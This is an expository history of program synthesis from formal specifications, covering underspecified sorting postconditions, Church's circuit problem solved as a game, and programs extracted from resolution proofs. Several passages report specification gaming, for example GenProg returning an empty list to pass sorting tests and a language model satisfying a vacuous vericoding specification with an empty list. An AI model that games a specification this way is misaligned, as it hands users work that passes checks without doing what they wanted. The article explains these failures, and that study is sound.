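# Program synthesis from formal specifications before language models, and the "evil genie" failure

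## What a synthesizer promises, and the "evil genie" complaint

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The user writes the specification, and a synthesizer, itself a program, searches for code that meets it. Before language models, the specification was usually a logical formula, though some tools took tests or examples instead. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1950s, and the survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) calls it the holy grail of computer science.

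A compiler also turns a description into running code. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of lecture notes, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes synthesizers from compilers by their use of search. A compiler applies transformation rules, on a schedule fixed in advance, to a text that already sets out how to do the task, whereas a synthesizer has to discover how. Solar-Lezama acknowledges that some aggressive optimizing compilers blur the line. This ability to discover how to do a task makes synthesizers attractive, but it also leads to a standing complaint that a synthesizer can behave like an evil genie, returning a program that meets every stated requirement but is not what the user wanted.

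### The problem and the guarantee

A specification commonly has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition is what must then be true of its output. For a square-root routine, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the output, squared, is within some tolerance of the input. The user's intent, by contrast, is what the user wants from the program, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Gulwani and colleagues remark that users often do not imagine the full scope of their intent until they begin working with a programmer or a synthesizer. So the intent is not always fully formed before someone tries to write it down.

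Write φ(x, y) for the specification, a formula relating an input x to an output y. The synthesis problem is then to find a program that makes the following true:

∃P ∀x φ(x, P(x))

In words, there is a program P such that for every input x, φ(x, P(x)) holds. If there is a precondition, φ(x, y) has the form pre(x) → post(x, y), so the output must meet the postcondition whenever the input meets the precondition. The order of the quantifiers matters because one program must produce an acceptable output for every input, which is a stronger requirement than that each input have some acceptable output.

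The first quantifier ranges over programs, which makes the formula second-order and hard to solve directly. Gulwani and colleagues point out that checking a single candidate is easier, because it only requires looking for an input on which the candidate fails. They illustrate this with a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the program returns m, then m must be in the list and no element may exceed it. Even this small formula has a gap, though the gap doesn't affect their explanation. The empty list has no largest element, so no program that always returns a number can satisfy the formula without the precondition that the list is not empty. And if we count programs that run forever, one that never returns anything satisfies the formula, because the formula constrains only results.

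Some synthesizers derive the precondition themselves. *Program Synthesis* (Mohan, LaFontaine and colleagues, 2023), a set of notes from a summer school, describes a procedure that takes a formula relating inputs to outputs. It returns expressions that compute the output and a precondition that is true of exactly those inputs for which an acceptable output exists.

The same notes contrast synthesis with ordinary verification, in which somebody writes both a program and a specification, then proves that the program obeys the specification. With a synthesizer, the user writes only the specification, and the program is "correct by construction". If the synthesizer is sound, its program satisfies φ on every input, including those that nobody would have thought to test. No finite set of tests can guarantee this for a program with unlimited inputs. But the guarantee does not cover properties that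 φ leaves out, or whether φ was the right formula to write. It also does not ensure that the synthesizer will produce a program. The problem is undecidable for a general-purpose programming language and an arbitrary specification, and Gulwani and colleagues note that the early tools, which worked by theorem proving or by rewriting, were not guaranteed even to stop.

### Sorting a list

Sorting shows clearly how easily φ leaves something out, because everybody knows the intent. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of integers into ascending order, and consider what it may do with the input [3, 1, 3].

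The natural first attempt at a postcondition is that the output is ordered: for any two positions i < j, the element at i is no greater than the element at j. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that a requirement holds only because the situation it applies to never arises.

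This has happened in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and designs by variation and selection, describes an evaluation by MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs in this way. The researchers gave GenProg a buggy sorting program and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. GenProg worked from tests rather than a formula, but the tests also failed to require that the output contain the input's elements.

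The user might therefore add that the output must have the same length as the input, but a list of zeros of that length would still satisfy the specification. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington teaching slide, describes a similar case in which a program required to produce an ordered array writes 1 into the first cell, 2 into the second, and so on, without reading the input. Competent people do write this postcondition. In a sorting example for Kiel University's testing tool CurryCheck, the postcondition requires only that the output be sorted and have the same length as the input, although the example also includes a fuller specification.

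Requiring the output to be ordered and to contain the same members as the input is still too weak, because a program may keep only one copy of a repeated element. *Case Study*, part of a tutorial for the verification language F*, starts from this specification and warns that it is "intentionally a bit weak" for this reason. Also requiring the same length is not enough, because a program can drop one of the 3s and add a second 1.

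| Postcondition | An output it allows for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| Ordered | [] |
| Ordered, same length | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ordered, same members | [1, 3] |
| Ordered, same length, same members | [1, 1, 3] |
| Ordered, each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] and no other |

The last line is the usual definition: the output is an ordered permutation of the input. *Proof-Based Synthesis of Sorting Algorithms Using Multisets in Theorema* (2019), which derives sorting programs by proving theorems, starts from just such a formula:

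∀X ∃V (M[V] = M[X] ∧ IsSorted[V])

Here M stands for the multiset of a list, meaning its elements and how many times each occurs. For integers, this completely determines the output, since two ordered lists with the same count of every value are the same list.

The sorting specification does not determine a single program. *Model-Driven Synthesis for Programming Tutors* (2020) uses the same pair of properties and notes that many implementations satisfy them. In the Theorema work, different choices within the proof call for different helper functions, such as one that inserts an element into a sorted list or one that splits off the minimum. Both lead to respectable algorithms. But a program that tries arrangements of the list until it finds an ordered one also satisfies the formula. A list of twenty distinct elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and a machine that tried a billion per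 second would need about 77 years to try them all. The user surely wanted something faster but did not specify it.

When the items are records instead of integers, requiring a sorted permutation no longer determines the output. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin give a postcondition for records with a sorting key: the output is a permutation of the input, and whenever x comes before y, either their keys are equal or x's key comes first. Records with equal keys may therefore appear in any order relative to each other. A clerk who sorts an alphabetical staff list by department will probably expect the names within each department to stay alphabetical, but a program that shuffles them still satisfies the postcondition. Requiring a stable sort fixes this, because it leaves records with equal keys in their original order. The Washington slide also mentions stability as a further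 complication.

### Two sets of programs

The formula φ defines a set of programs, those that satisfy it on every input. The user's intent defines a second set, the programs the user would accept after seeing what they do. A synthesizer chooses from the first set, and its only information about the second is φ. Underspecification means that the first set contains programs the user would reject. An evil genie failure occurs when the synthesizer returns one of them.

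Each clause that the user added to the sorting specification made the first set smaller. A specification can also be too strong. If the user had written "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" in the definition of ordered, and also asked for a permutation, no output for [3, 1, 3] would be acceptable, so no program could meet the specification. The user has a good chance of discovering that mistake. Mohan and colleagues compare the exchange to a Socratic dialogue, in which the tool exposes corner cases that make a specification impossible to meet and the user decides what to do about them. When a specification is too weak, there is no such exchange. The synthesizer produces a program, the proof succeeds, and the user learns of the omission only by looking at the program or when it causes a problem.

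Researchers in the field have long drawn this distinction. *Bottom-up Synthesis of Recursive Functional Programs using Angelic Execution* (2021) presents a synthesizer that works from examples. The paper states that a successful run always yields a program consistent with the examples, but that this program "may or may not be the program intended by the user". Its results table has a separate column for whether the program was the desired one. Solar-Lezama points out that a good choice among the satisfying programs can decide whether a system is useful, and on those practical grounds he sets aside the reply that users who supply a partial specification "have no right to complain".

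### Four faults

The phrase "wrong specification" covers at least four different mistakes, and they call for different remedies.

The most common mistake in the sorting example is a postcondition that is too weak, and the weakness can be easy to miss. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a test of programs written together with machine-checked proofs, contains a specification meant to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. One clause requires, in effect, that x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The empty list satisfies this clause whatever the input. For every x, the left side of the "if and only if" is false because the result contains nothing, and the right side is false because x occurs zero times in it. A language model found this, and the proof checker accepted the empty list. Any selection of distinct elements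 from the input, in sorted order, would also have passed. The specification should have required separately that the result has the same members as the input and that no member occurs twice in the result.

A second mistake is a precondition that no input meets. Suppose a sorting routine may assume that its input is strictly increasing and also contains a repeated element, which is impossible. The formula pre(x) → post(x, y) is then true for every input and output, so every program satisfies the specification. The conflict is obvious in this short example, but two engineers can each add a reasonable assumption to a long list without noticing that the two conflict. A similar mistake can occur with programs that run continuously. Mohan and colleagues imagine a button that must stay red until someone clicks it. If the specification lets the program control the clicks, the program can meet the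 requirement by preventing all clicks.

A requirement can also be wrong. If the user writes "greater than or equal to" but means "less than or equal to", a correct synthesizer will deliver a program that sorts into descending order. No program that satisfies this specification is acceptable to the user, so a better way of choosing among the satisfying programs won't help. It can help when a postcondition is too weak, because the program the user had in mind is still among the candidates.

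Lastly, the formal model may misdescribe the world. The general version of sorting in the F* tutorial requires the comparison between elements to be a total order, so that any two can be ranked. Floating-point numbers include a special value, "not a number", that is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than anything. A proof that assumes a total order does not cover a list containing that value. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes another case. William Punch and some physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring them with the physicists' own well-vetted energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists did want low energy, but their equations misdescribed carbon. They patched the model, the search found another arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists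 gave up the collaboration.

### Wilson's complaint

The "evil genie" complaint entered recent discussion of these tools through *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), an episode of the podcast Signals and Threads. In the episode, Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street talks with Will Wilson, founder and chief executive of the software-testing company Antithesis. Wilson says that tools for generating code from specifications existed for "20, 30 years" before ChatGPT, but that nobody ever used them because "they all acted like evil genies". A user would state what a program should do, and the tool would produce one that "exactly matched your specification and totally did not do what you wanted".

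Both speakers have a stake in the subject. Wilson's living depends on the belief that software needs more checking than it gets, and Jane Street is a customer of Antithesis and led its first major round of investment. But Wilson made the remark when Minsky asked him where the Antithesis approach falls short, and he applied the worry to automated testing as much as to formal proof, so it was hardly a sales pitch. Still, the remark was offhand, and he named no tool and gave no figures.

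It also contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first, that such tools existed for decades, is true, and Wilson's figure is if anything too low, since researchers were extracting programs from proofs by 1969. The second, that nobody used them, has to be checked against what people did in practice. The third, that people stayed away because the tools behaved like evil genies, is the hardest to establish. Even a hundred evil genie failures would not show that they drove anyone away. The same users might have left because the tools were slow, could build only tiny programs, or required a logician to operate them. In his reply, Minsky puts more weight on the difficulty of the problem.

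Wilson's description is also imprecise. If users had said exactly what they wanted, a program that matched their words would have been what they wanted. Presumably he means that they said everything they thought needed saying. This is the same underspecification as in the sorting example, and it can produce an unwanted program without any ill will on the genie's part.

The simplest kind of search lists candidate programs in some order, often from shortest to longest, and checks each against φ. "Return the empty list" is about as short as a program can be, so a search in that order reaches it long before a real sorting routine, which needs comparisons and some form of repetition. If φ requires only an ordered output, the search stops there, because the empty list counts as ordered. To the user this looks like a deliberate misreading. A human programmer given the same inadequate specification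 would have written a real sorting routine, understanding from the word "sort" what the formula left out, but the search has only the formula. Other search methods try candidates in a different order and may find a better program first, but none of them can reject a program for lacking a property that the formula doesn't require.

### Older warnings

The comparison with magic is much older than the podcast. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article by the mathematician who founded cybernetics, cites several tales in which the agencies of magic are "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Wiener also cites the genie and the fisherman from the *Arabian Nights*, though that genie is hostile rather than literal-minded. His industrial example is a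 bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

He was speaking only of machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that we cannot step in once they have started, a condition that people who quote the line tend to drop. A synthesizer usually doesn't meet it, because the user can read, test and discard the program before it does any harm. If a sorting routine always returns an empty list, the user will notice the first time they try it. The condition is closer to being met when the program is long, or when its fault shows only on rare inputs.

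In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short piece for Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a mathematical form to the old story of the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them (k < n), will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

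Russell's argument concerns optimizers and applies only partly to synthesis. If a synthesizer accepts any program that satisfies φ, the values of the variables φ neglects simply depend on which satisfying program it finds first. They are pushed toward extremes only when the synthesizer also minimizes something, such as the program's length or the number of instructions it executes. Then, if φ does not protect the contents of an output list, minimization favors returning an empty list because it takes the least work to produce.

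## 1957–1969: Church's circuit problem and its solution as a game

The circuit that controls a lift runs continuously, unlike a sorting routine, which stops once it has returned a list. At every tick of its clock, the circuit receives a signal and must respond immediately, before any later signals arrive. Computer scientists call such a device, or a program that behaves like one, a reactive system. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church raised the synthesis problem for these circuits in a talk at Cornell University. He supposed that the designer had expressed the requirement "in some suitable logistic system" and asked for a method that would either find a circuit satisfying it or "determine that there is no such circuit" (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Church's Problem and a Tour through Automata Theory*).

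The requirement to determine when no such circuit exists makes the problem much harder. A search can run for a year without finding a circuit, and this doesn't prove that there is none.

In the form later researchers settled on, the circuit receives one input bit, α(t), at each tick t and immediately produces one output bit, β(t). A circuit has a fixed number of memory cells, so it has finitely many states, and a table listing the output bit and next state for each state and input bit describes it completely. The specification is a formula φ(α, β) about the two infinite streams of bits. The task is to decide whether some finite-state machine makes φ true for every input stream, and to construct one if so. When such a machine exists, the specification is called realizable. Church had not explicitly restricted the question to finite-state machines, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025)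 points out. Researchers narrowed the question after the finite-state case had been solved.

### A logic of ticks and streams

The "suitable logistic system" became monadic second-order logic over the natural numbers, which stand for ticks of the clock. The logic has variables for single ticks and for sets of ticks, and a stream of bits is the set of ticks at which the bit is 1. Basic formulas are statements that one tick directly follows another, that one tick is earlier than another, or that a tick belongs to a set. Larger formulas are built from these with "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which apply to both ticks and sets. The logic is second-order because it quantifies over sets, and monadic because it doesn't quantify over relations between ticks.

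This is enough to express a good deal about endless behaviour. "Infinitely many outputs are 0", for instance, becomes

∀s ∃t (s < t ∧ β(t) = 0)

In words, after every tick there is a later one at which the output is 0. The logic is also weak enough that a machine can decide whether any sentence in it is true. *On a Decision Method in Restricted Second Order Arithmetic*, Büchi's paper for a 1960 congress, gives a procedure for doing so.

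### The environment as an opponent

*The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) credits the automata theorist Robert McNaughton with observing that Church's problem is a question about a game. In each round, one player, the environment, chooses an input bit, and the other player, the system, sees it and answers with an output bit. The rounds continue forever, and the system wins if the resulting input and output streams satisfy φ. A circuit that satisfies φ on every input is therefore equivalent to a strategy that wins for the system however the environment plays. The real environment need not be hostile, but treating it as an opponent expresses the requirement that the circuit work for every input.

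Nobody can finish a game of this kind. Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, the report that solved Church's problem, leave the reader to "meditate about the sense in which such a game can actually be played". But a person can work out who wins a small one. Thomas gives this specification:

1. Whenever the input is 1, the output is 1.
2. The output is never 0 twice in a row.
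3. If infinitely many inputs are 0, then infinitely many outputs are 0.

To satisfy the first two conditions, the system has to store only its last output, so two states are enough. Suppose it starts as if its last output had been 1.

| Last output | Input | Outputs that keep conditions 1 and 2 | Output chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

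The system has a choice only in the second row, and it wins by always outputting 0 there. Each time the input is 0, the system either outputs 0 or did so on the previous step, so infinitely many 0s in the input produce infinitely many 0s in the output. For example, the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 produce the outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

If a single condition replaces all three, requiring each output to equal the next input, or β(t) = α(t + 1), then every input stream has an acceptable output stream, namely the same stream with its first bit removed. But no circuit can produce it, because the system must choose β(t) before the environment chooses α(t + 1). This is again the difference in the order of quantifiers. The environment wins by always playing the opposite of the system's last output, a strategy that also needs only two states. A designer could easily write such a condition by accident, for example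 by requiring a lift to be waiting already at the floor where the next passenger will call.

The knowledge a circuit lacks may concern the whole input stream rather than any particular tick. In their course slides *Logic, games and synthesis*, Muscholl and Gimbert (2012) ask why no circuit can output finitely many 1s exactly when it receives infinitely many. The environment can defeat any circuit by repeating the circuit's last output as its next input. The two streams then contain either infinitely many 1s each or finitely many each, and the condition fails in both cases.

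### From formula to circuit

Büchi and Landweber's theorem, published in a journal in 1969, covers every specification this logic can express. For each one, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy, a finite-state machine can carry out that strategy, and an algorithm determines who wins and builds the machine.

The two players cannot both have winning strategies. If they did, we could play one against the other, and the resulting pair of streams would both satisfy and violate φ. It is less obvious that at least one player has a winning strategy, since mathematicians can use the axiom of choice to construct infinite games in which neither player has one. Martin Davis had already proved that this cannot happen in the kind of game Church's problem produces. Büchi and Landweber then showed that the winner needs only finite memory, and their algorithm depends on this result.

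The crudest version of the algorithm lists all finite-state machines for both players and checks in turn whether each one wins. Büchi's earlier procedure can settle each check because the logic can express the claim that a given machine wins. One player or the other must have a winning machine, so the search always ends. If no circuit meets the specification, the designer gets a machine for the environment that defeats every possible circuit.

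Büchi and Landweber also gave a direct construction, which later authors simplified. In the version Thomas presents, the first step is to convert the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the play and determines whether it satisfies the formula. Thomas compares it to a referee. The result depends only on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. Building the automaton piece by piece from the formula is straightforward until the formula contains "there is a set such that". The automaton would then have to guess the set as it reads, which gives it many possible runs over the same play, but the game needs an automaton with only one. McNaughton had shown in 1966 how to replace a guessing automaton with an equivalent one that doesn't guess, and Büchi and Landweber relied on this result.

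The construction then turns the automaton into a game graph. The automaton reads an input bit and an output bit together, so each of its steps is split into a move for the environment followed by a move for the system. For the three conditions above, Thomas obtains a graph with seven positions. Once the system has broken condition 1 or 2, the play enters a pair of these positions and never leaves it.

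When the system only has to avoid certain bad positions, an algorithm can find the winner by working backwards from them. It adds to the bad set any position where the environment can move into the set, and any position where every move the system has leads into it. It repeats this until there is nothing more to add. If the starting position is still outside the set, the system wins, because it always has a move that keeps it outside.

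Conditions about what happens infinitely often require repeated calculations of this sort, and the system may also have to remember where the play has been. Thomas gives an example with three positions in a row, where the system must keep visiting both ends. In the middle, it has to know which end it visited last. In general, it is enough to keep a list of positions ordered by latest visit and a marker showing where the current position stood in the list before this visit. There are finitely many such lists, so a circuit can store the current one, but their number grows quickly. Muscholl and Gimbert put the extra memory at n! · n states for a graph of n positions, which is about 36 million for ten.

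The theorem implies that if any strategy wins, even one with unlimited memory, then a finite-state strategy also wins. Suppose a device must repeat each input bit, so that 1, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, while producing one output bit per tick. It never needs to see future input, but it falls further and further behind and has to store an ever longer stretch of input, which no finite-state machine can do. The logic therefore cannot express this requirement, since otherwise the theorem would imply that such a machine exists. Büchi and Landweber's guarantee covers every specification in the logic because the logic excludes requirements like this one, including some that a user might want.

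Michael Rabin found a second solution, which represents a whole strategy as an infinite tree. The tree branches on each input bit, so each path is a possible input stream, and the labels along the path are the system's answers. In *Decidability of Second-Order Theories and Automata on Infinite Trees*, Rabin developed automata that read such trees. To solve Church's problem, we build an automaton that accepts exactly those trees in which every path satisfies φ, and test whether it accepts any tree. If it does, it also accepts one with a finite description, and this description is the circuit. Rabin published the application to Church's problem in 1972.

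### Every winning strategy counts alike

The theorem does not distinguish among winning strategies. Thomas notes that the first two conditions of his example have a trivial solution, which is to output 1 for ever. This solution is comparable to the empty list. Condition 3 excludes it, but a circuit that answers the first million 0s with 1s before it starts to follow the table still satisfies all three conditions, because no finite delay affects whether something happens infinitely often. A user who wants a prompt answer has to write a deadline into the formula.

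Büchi and Landweber knew this, and remark at the end of their report that a solution may idle within the safe positions until some fixed time and only then start working towards its goal. That time may even depend on the input and be reset during play. They pose the problem of finding a general scheme that would yield every solution, but do not ask which solution a user would prefer.

*Reactive Synthesis*, a set of lecture notes, uses the more practical example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared resource. The specification requires it to grant every request eventually and never to grant both clients access at once. One machine that satisfies this issues a grant only when there is an open request. Another always grants access to one client, whether or not anyone has asked, and switches when the other client makes a request. The unrequested grants may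 be harmless on a communication bus, but they would do harm if the resource were a locked room. Some later algorithms prefer the machine with the fewest states, but here that would select the machine that issues unrequested grants. In slides for a 2008 talk, Thomas likewise treats the search for economical or prompt strategies as a further topic, after the solution of Church's problem.

### The cost

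The first difficulty is translating the formula into an automaton. Replacing a guessing automaton with one that doesn't guess can increase the number of states exponentially. A formula with nested quantifiers may require this step repeatedly, each time starting from the enlarged automaton, so the number of states can grow as a tower of exponentials. Starting from 2, raising 2 to the power of each result gives 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. Computer scientists call a complexity non-elementary when no tower of fixed height bounds it. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (2024) states that every translation from this logic to the automata used in such games has non-elementary complexity.

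Avoiding automata would not remove the difficulty. Albert Meyer proved in 1972 that deciding whether a sentence is true is non-elementary, even in a weaker form of the logic whose set variables stand only for finite sets. Synthesis is at least as hard, because a specification may be a sentence that doesn't mention the input or output, and a circuit satisfying it exists exactly when the sentence is true. In *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets* (1975), Meyer concluded more generally that the existence of a decision procedure doesn't even suggest that a practical one exists.

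In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, Stockmeyer and Meyer give a proof, dating from 1974, that any circuit that correctly decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols in the weaker logic contains more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Even if its gates were the size of protons, such a circuit would not fit in the known universe. The bound applies to a single circuit that handles every sentence up to that length, and many individual sentences are easy to decide. Thomas's three conditions, for example, led to a graph with seven positions. But a designer who writes a longer specification cannot be sure it will be easy.

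Büchi and Landweber did not claim that their method was useful. They wrote that they had "not seriously investigated" whether it could be improved enough for circuit design, and they thought the computers of the day could not carry out a significant part of it. Wilson's explanation therefore does not fit this first general solution. Designers in the 1960s could not have been put off by circuits that satisfied the formula but not its intent, because they had no machine that could produce them. Practical tools came decades later, after researchers had turned to temporal logic, a more restricted language for which synthesis takes doubly exponential time.

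## 1969–1992: Programs extracted from proofs

Church's circuits have to respond before they know what is coming, but a program that reads its whole input, returns a result and stops does not. For programs of this second kind, researchers found a route from formula to code that goes through a mathematical proof. Suppose somebody proves

∀x ∃y φ(x, y)

The theorem to prove is that every input x has an acceptable output y. It doesn't mention a program, but a proof of it often shows how to find y. If we prove that every list has a sorted version by taking the elements one at a time and inserting each where it belongs, we have described a sorting routine. A synthesizer can therefore search for a proof and then extract the program from it. At a conference in Washington in May 1969, Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) presented one system that worked this way, and Richard Waldinger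 and Richard Lee presented another.

### Resolution

Both systems used resolution, a rule of inference that J. Alan Robinson introduced in 1965. In *Resolution Theorem Proving*, Keller (2013) finds earlier hints of it in work by Dag Prawitz in 1960 and Jacques Herbrand in the 1930s.

Resolution applies to clauses, which are one or more basic statements joined by "or", where any statement may have a "not" in front. Resolution infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", because C must hold if A is true and B must hold if A is false. If cancelling A and "not A" leaves nothing, the two clauses contradict each other.

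Statements that contain variables may have to be adjusted before they match. Unification finds a substitution that makes two expressions identical and commits to no more than it has to. Green's simplest example shows how the two ideas work together. A robot can push an object from place b to place c. Let At(p, s) mean that the object is at p in state s, and let push(b, c, s) be the state that results from pushing it from b to c, starting in state s. The prover works by contradiction, so it starts from what it knows and the opposite of what it wants to prove:

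1. At(b, s₀). In the initial state, the object is at b.
2. not At(b, s) or At(c, push(b, c, s)). If the object is at b, pushing it to c puts it at c.
3. not At(c, t). In no state t is the object at c.

The first step resolves clause 3 with clause 2. Unification replaces t with push(b, c, s), the statements about c cancel, and "not At(b, s)" remains. The second step resolves this with clause 1, replacing s with s₀. Nothing remains, so the three clauses contradict one another. The first two are given, so the third must be false, and some state has the object at c.

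Keller notes that resolution is complete for refutation: if a set of clauses is contradictory, some series of resolution steps will show the contradiction. If the clauses are consistent, however, the search may never end. A designer using Büchi and Landweber's algorithm could in principle always find out if no circuit existed, while a user of a resolution prover might learn only that the prover had not found a proof yet.

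### Green's system and PROW

The two substitutions in this proof also identify the state in which the object is at c. To record them, Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, added a term he called the answer literal to clause 3. The clause becomes "not At(c, t) or Answer(t)", meaning that either the object is not at c in state t, or t is an answer. The Answer term doesn't affect the reasoning, but each substitution changes it. After the first step it is Answer(push(b, c, s)), and after the second it is Answer(push(b, c, s₀)), so the robot's program is to push the object from b to c. With a further axiom about pushing the object from c to d, the same method produces a program of two pushes.

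Some proofs produce two possible answers. In another of Green's examples, a machine has to get from a to d. Action i takes it to either b or c, but the axioms don't determine which. Action j leads from b to d, and k from c to d. The prover can show that d is reachable, but its answer is "i and then j, or i and then k", which the machine cannot follow. Green added axioms describing a test and a conditional operation, and made the prover reject any clause with two answers that it couldn't unify. The prover then produced a usable program, which takes action i, then j if the machine is at b and k otherwise.

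Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* presented his prover, QA3, as a program that answered questions from stored facts. To make it write programs, he supplied a formula R(x, y) that is true when y is a correct output for x. With this formula, QA3 could check whether a given y was correct for a given x, or find a correct y for a given x. It could also try to prove that a user's program g was correct, by proving ∀x R(x, g(x)), or construct a program from a proof of ∀x ∃y R(x, y). Green thought R was often much easier to write than the program, and considered a problem "not well defined until an effective test for its solution is provided".

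His first programming problem was to put a pair of distinct numbers in order. He gave QA3 six axioms: two about taking a pair apart, two about conditionals, one linking the "less than" test in the programming language LISP to "less than" in the logic, and the specification itself. QA3 found a proof, from which it obtained this program:

if first(x) < second(x) then x else pair(second(x), first(x))

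Green notes that he gave the theorem prover "only the necessary axioms". Choosing them was a substantial part of the work, because every irrelevant axiom gives the search more clauses to combine.

Sorting a list of any length requires recursion, and the user had to do much more to get a recursive program. Green named the function, fixed its number of arguments, and included in the question the induction hypothesis that the function already sorts the list without its first element. He also supplied a function that inserts an element into a sorted list. QA3 still failed to find the program in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand. After he reformulated the problem with different axioms, QA3 produced a correct program that sorts the rest of the list and inserts the first element into the result. The specification required only an ordered list with the same members as the input,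 so, as in the earlier sorting example, it didn't fix how many times each number appears. Green explained that he had lists without repeated numbers in mind, but the formula doesn't include this condition.

QA3's success on puzzles also depended heavily on how the user set them up. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, and many of their attempts produced no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 easily solved the puzzle for three discs. It generated 98 clauses and kept 25, of which 12 were unnecessary for the proof. To make substantial changes to the search strategy, users had to know LISP and modify the prover, which took about a day on average.

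Waldinger and Lee's PROW (1969) also produced LISP programs from specifications in logic. Green says the main difference between the two systems was that QA3's axioms described both the problem and the programming language, while PROW's described only the problem. QA3's prover could waste time using one kind of axiom where it needed the other. Once PROW had completed a proof, a separate post-processor turned it into a program and could convert recursion into loops. Users could get programs in other languages by changing the post-processor.

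Waldinger and Lee wrote that PROW's programs "do not have to be debugged", and Green wrote that programs made by his method have no errors. Both claims hold only relative to the specification, but the more immediate problem was that the systems could produce very little. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, a proposal from SRI, attributes the "disappointing performance" of the earlier work partly to weak theorem provers. It also criticizes the need for users to express theorems in an unnatural language.

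Green's answer literals were still in use decades after QA3. *Program Synthesis in Saturation* (2024) adds them to a modern first-order prover and modifies its rules so that the answers contain only things a computer can compute. In initial experiments, the modified prover produced programs efficiently, but only ones without recursion.

### The deductive tableau

Recursion also held the first systems back, according to Manna and Waldinger's *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978). A recursive program comes from a proof by mathematical induction, which was hard to express in a form that resolution could use. By the late 1970s, some provers could carry out induction, but their designers had dropped support for theorems of the form "there is a y such that", which synthesis needs. Meanwhile, many synthesis researchers had abandoned theorem proving and were rewriting specifications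 or slow programs directly.

MIT's *Lecture 25* illustrates this rewriting approach with an example from Rod Burstall and John Darlington's work of 1977. The Fibonacci function f adds its two previous values, and a program that follows this definition literally recomputes the same values so often that its running time grows exponentially. The user introduces a new function g(x), which returns the pair f(x + 1), f(x). Applying a few simple rules then gives a way to compute g(x + 1) from g(x) with one addition, so the running time becomes linear. Burstall and Darlington called the invention of g a "eureka" step, because the rules didn't supply it. In *Synthesis*, Manna and Waldinger (1979) described DEDALUS, a working system that also used rewriting but started from specifications that didn't suggest an algorithm.

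The deductive tableau, published in a journal in 1980, combined rewriting, unification and induction. It is a table with columns for assertions, goals and output. The prover may assume the assertions and may try to prove the goals. The output beside a goal is an expression that would be a correct result if the goal were true. Each rule adds a line without changing the table's overall meaning. The derivation ends when a line has the goal "true" and an output that uses only operations in the target programming language.

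For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, the specification is that the output z must be at least as large as both and equal to one of them.

| Line | Assertion | Goal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | a ≤ z and b ≤ z and (z = a or z = b) | z |
| 2 | | a ≤ z and b ≤ z and z = a | z |
| 3 | | a ≤ z and b ≤ z and z = b | z |
| 4 | | b ≤ a | a |
| 5 | | a ≤ b | b |
| 6 | u ≤ v or v ≤ u | | |
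| 7 | | not (a ≤ b) | a |
| 8 | | true | if a ≤ b then b else a |

Line 1 is the specification, and its output is still unknown. Lines 2 and 3 separate the two ways of meeting the specification. In line 2, replacing z with a makes the condition z = a true and changes the output to a. It also turns a ≤ z into a ≤ a, which is always true, so only b ≤ a remains to be proved. Line 4 therefore means that a is a correct result if b ≤ a. Line 5 follows from line 3 in the same way, with b in place of a.

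Neither remaining goal is true for all numbers, so the proof has to consider cases. Line 6 is the general fact that, of any two numbers, one is less than or equal to the other. Resolving it with line 4 produces line 7, since b ≤ a must hold whenever a ≤ b doesn't. Lines 5 and 7 cover opposite cases, and the resolution rule for goals combines them. If the two goals cancel on a statement P, their outputs become the two branches of "if P then … else …". The if-statement comes directly from the case split in the proof, so the proof doesn't leave a pair of answers as it did in Green's example.

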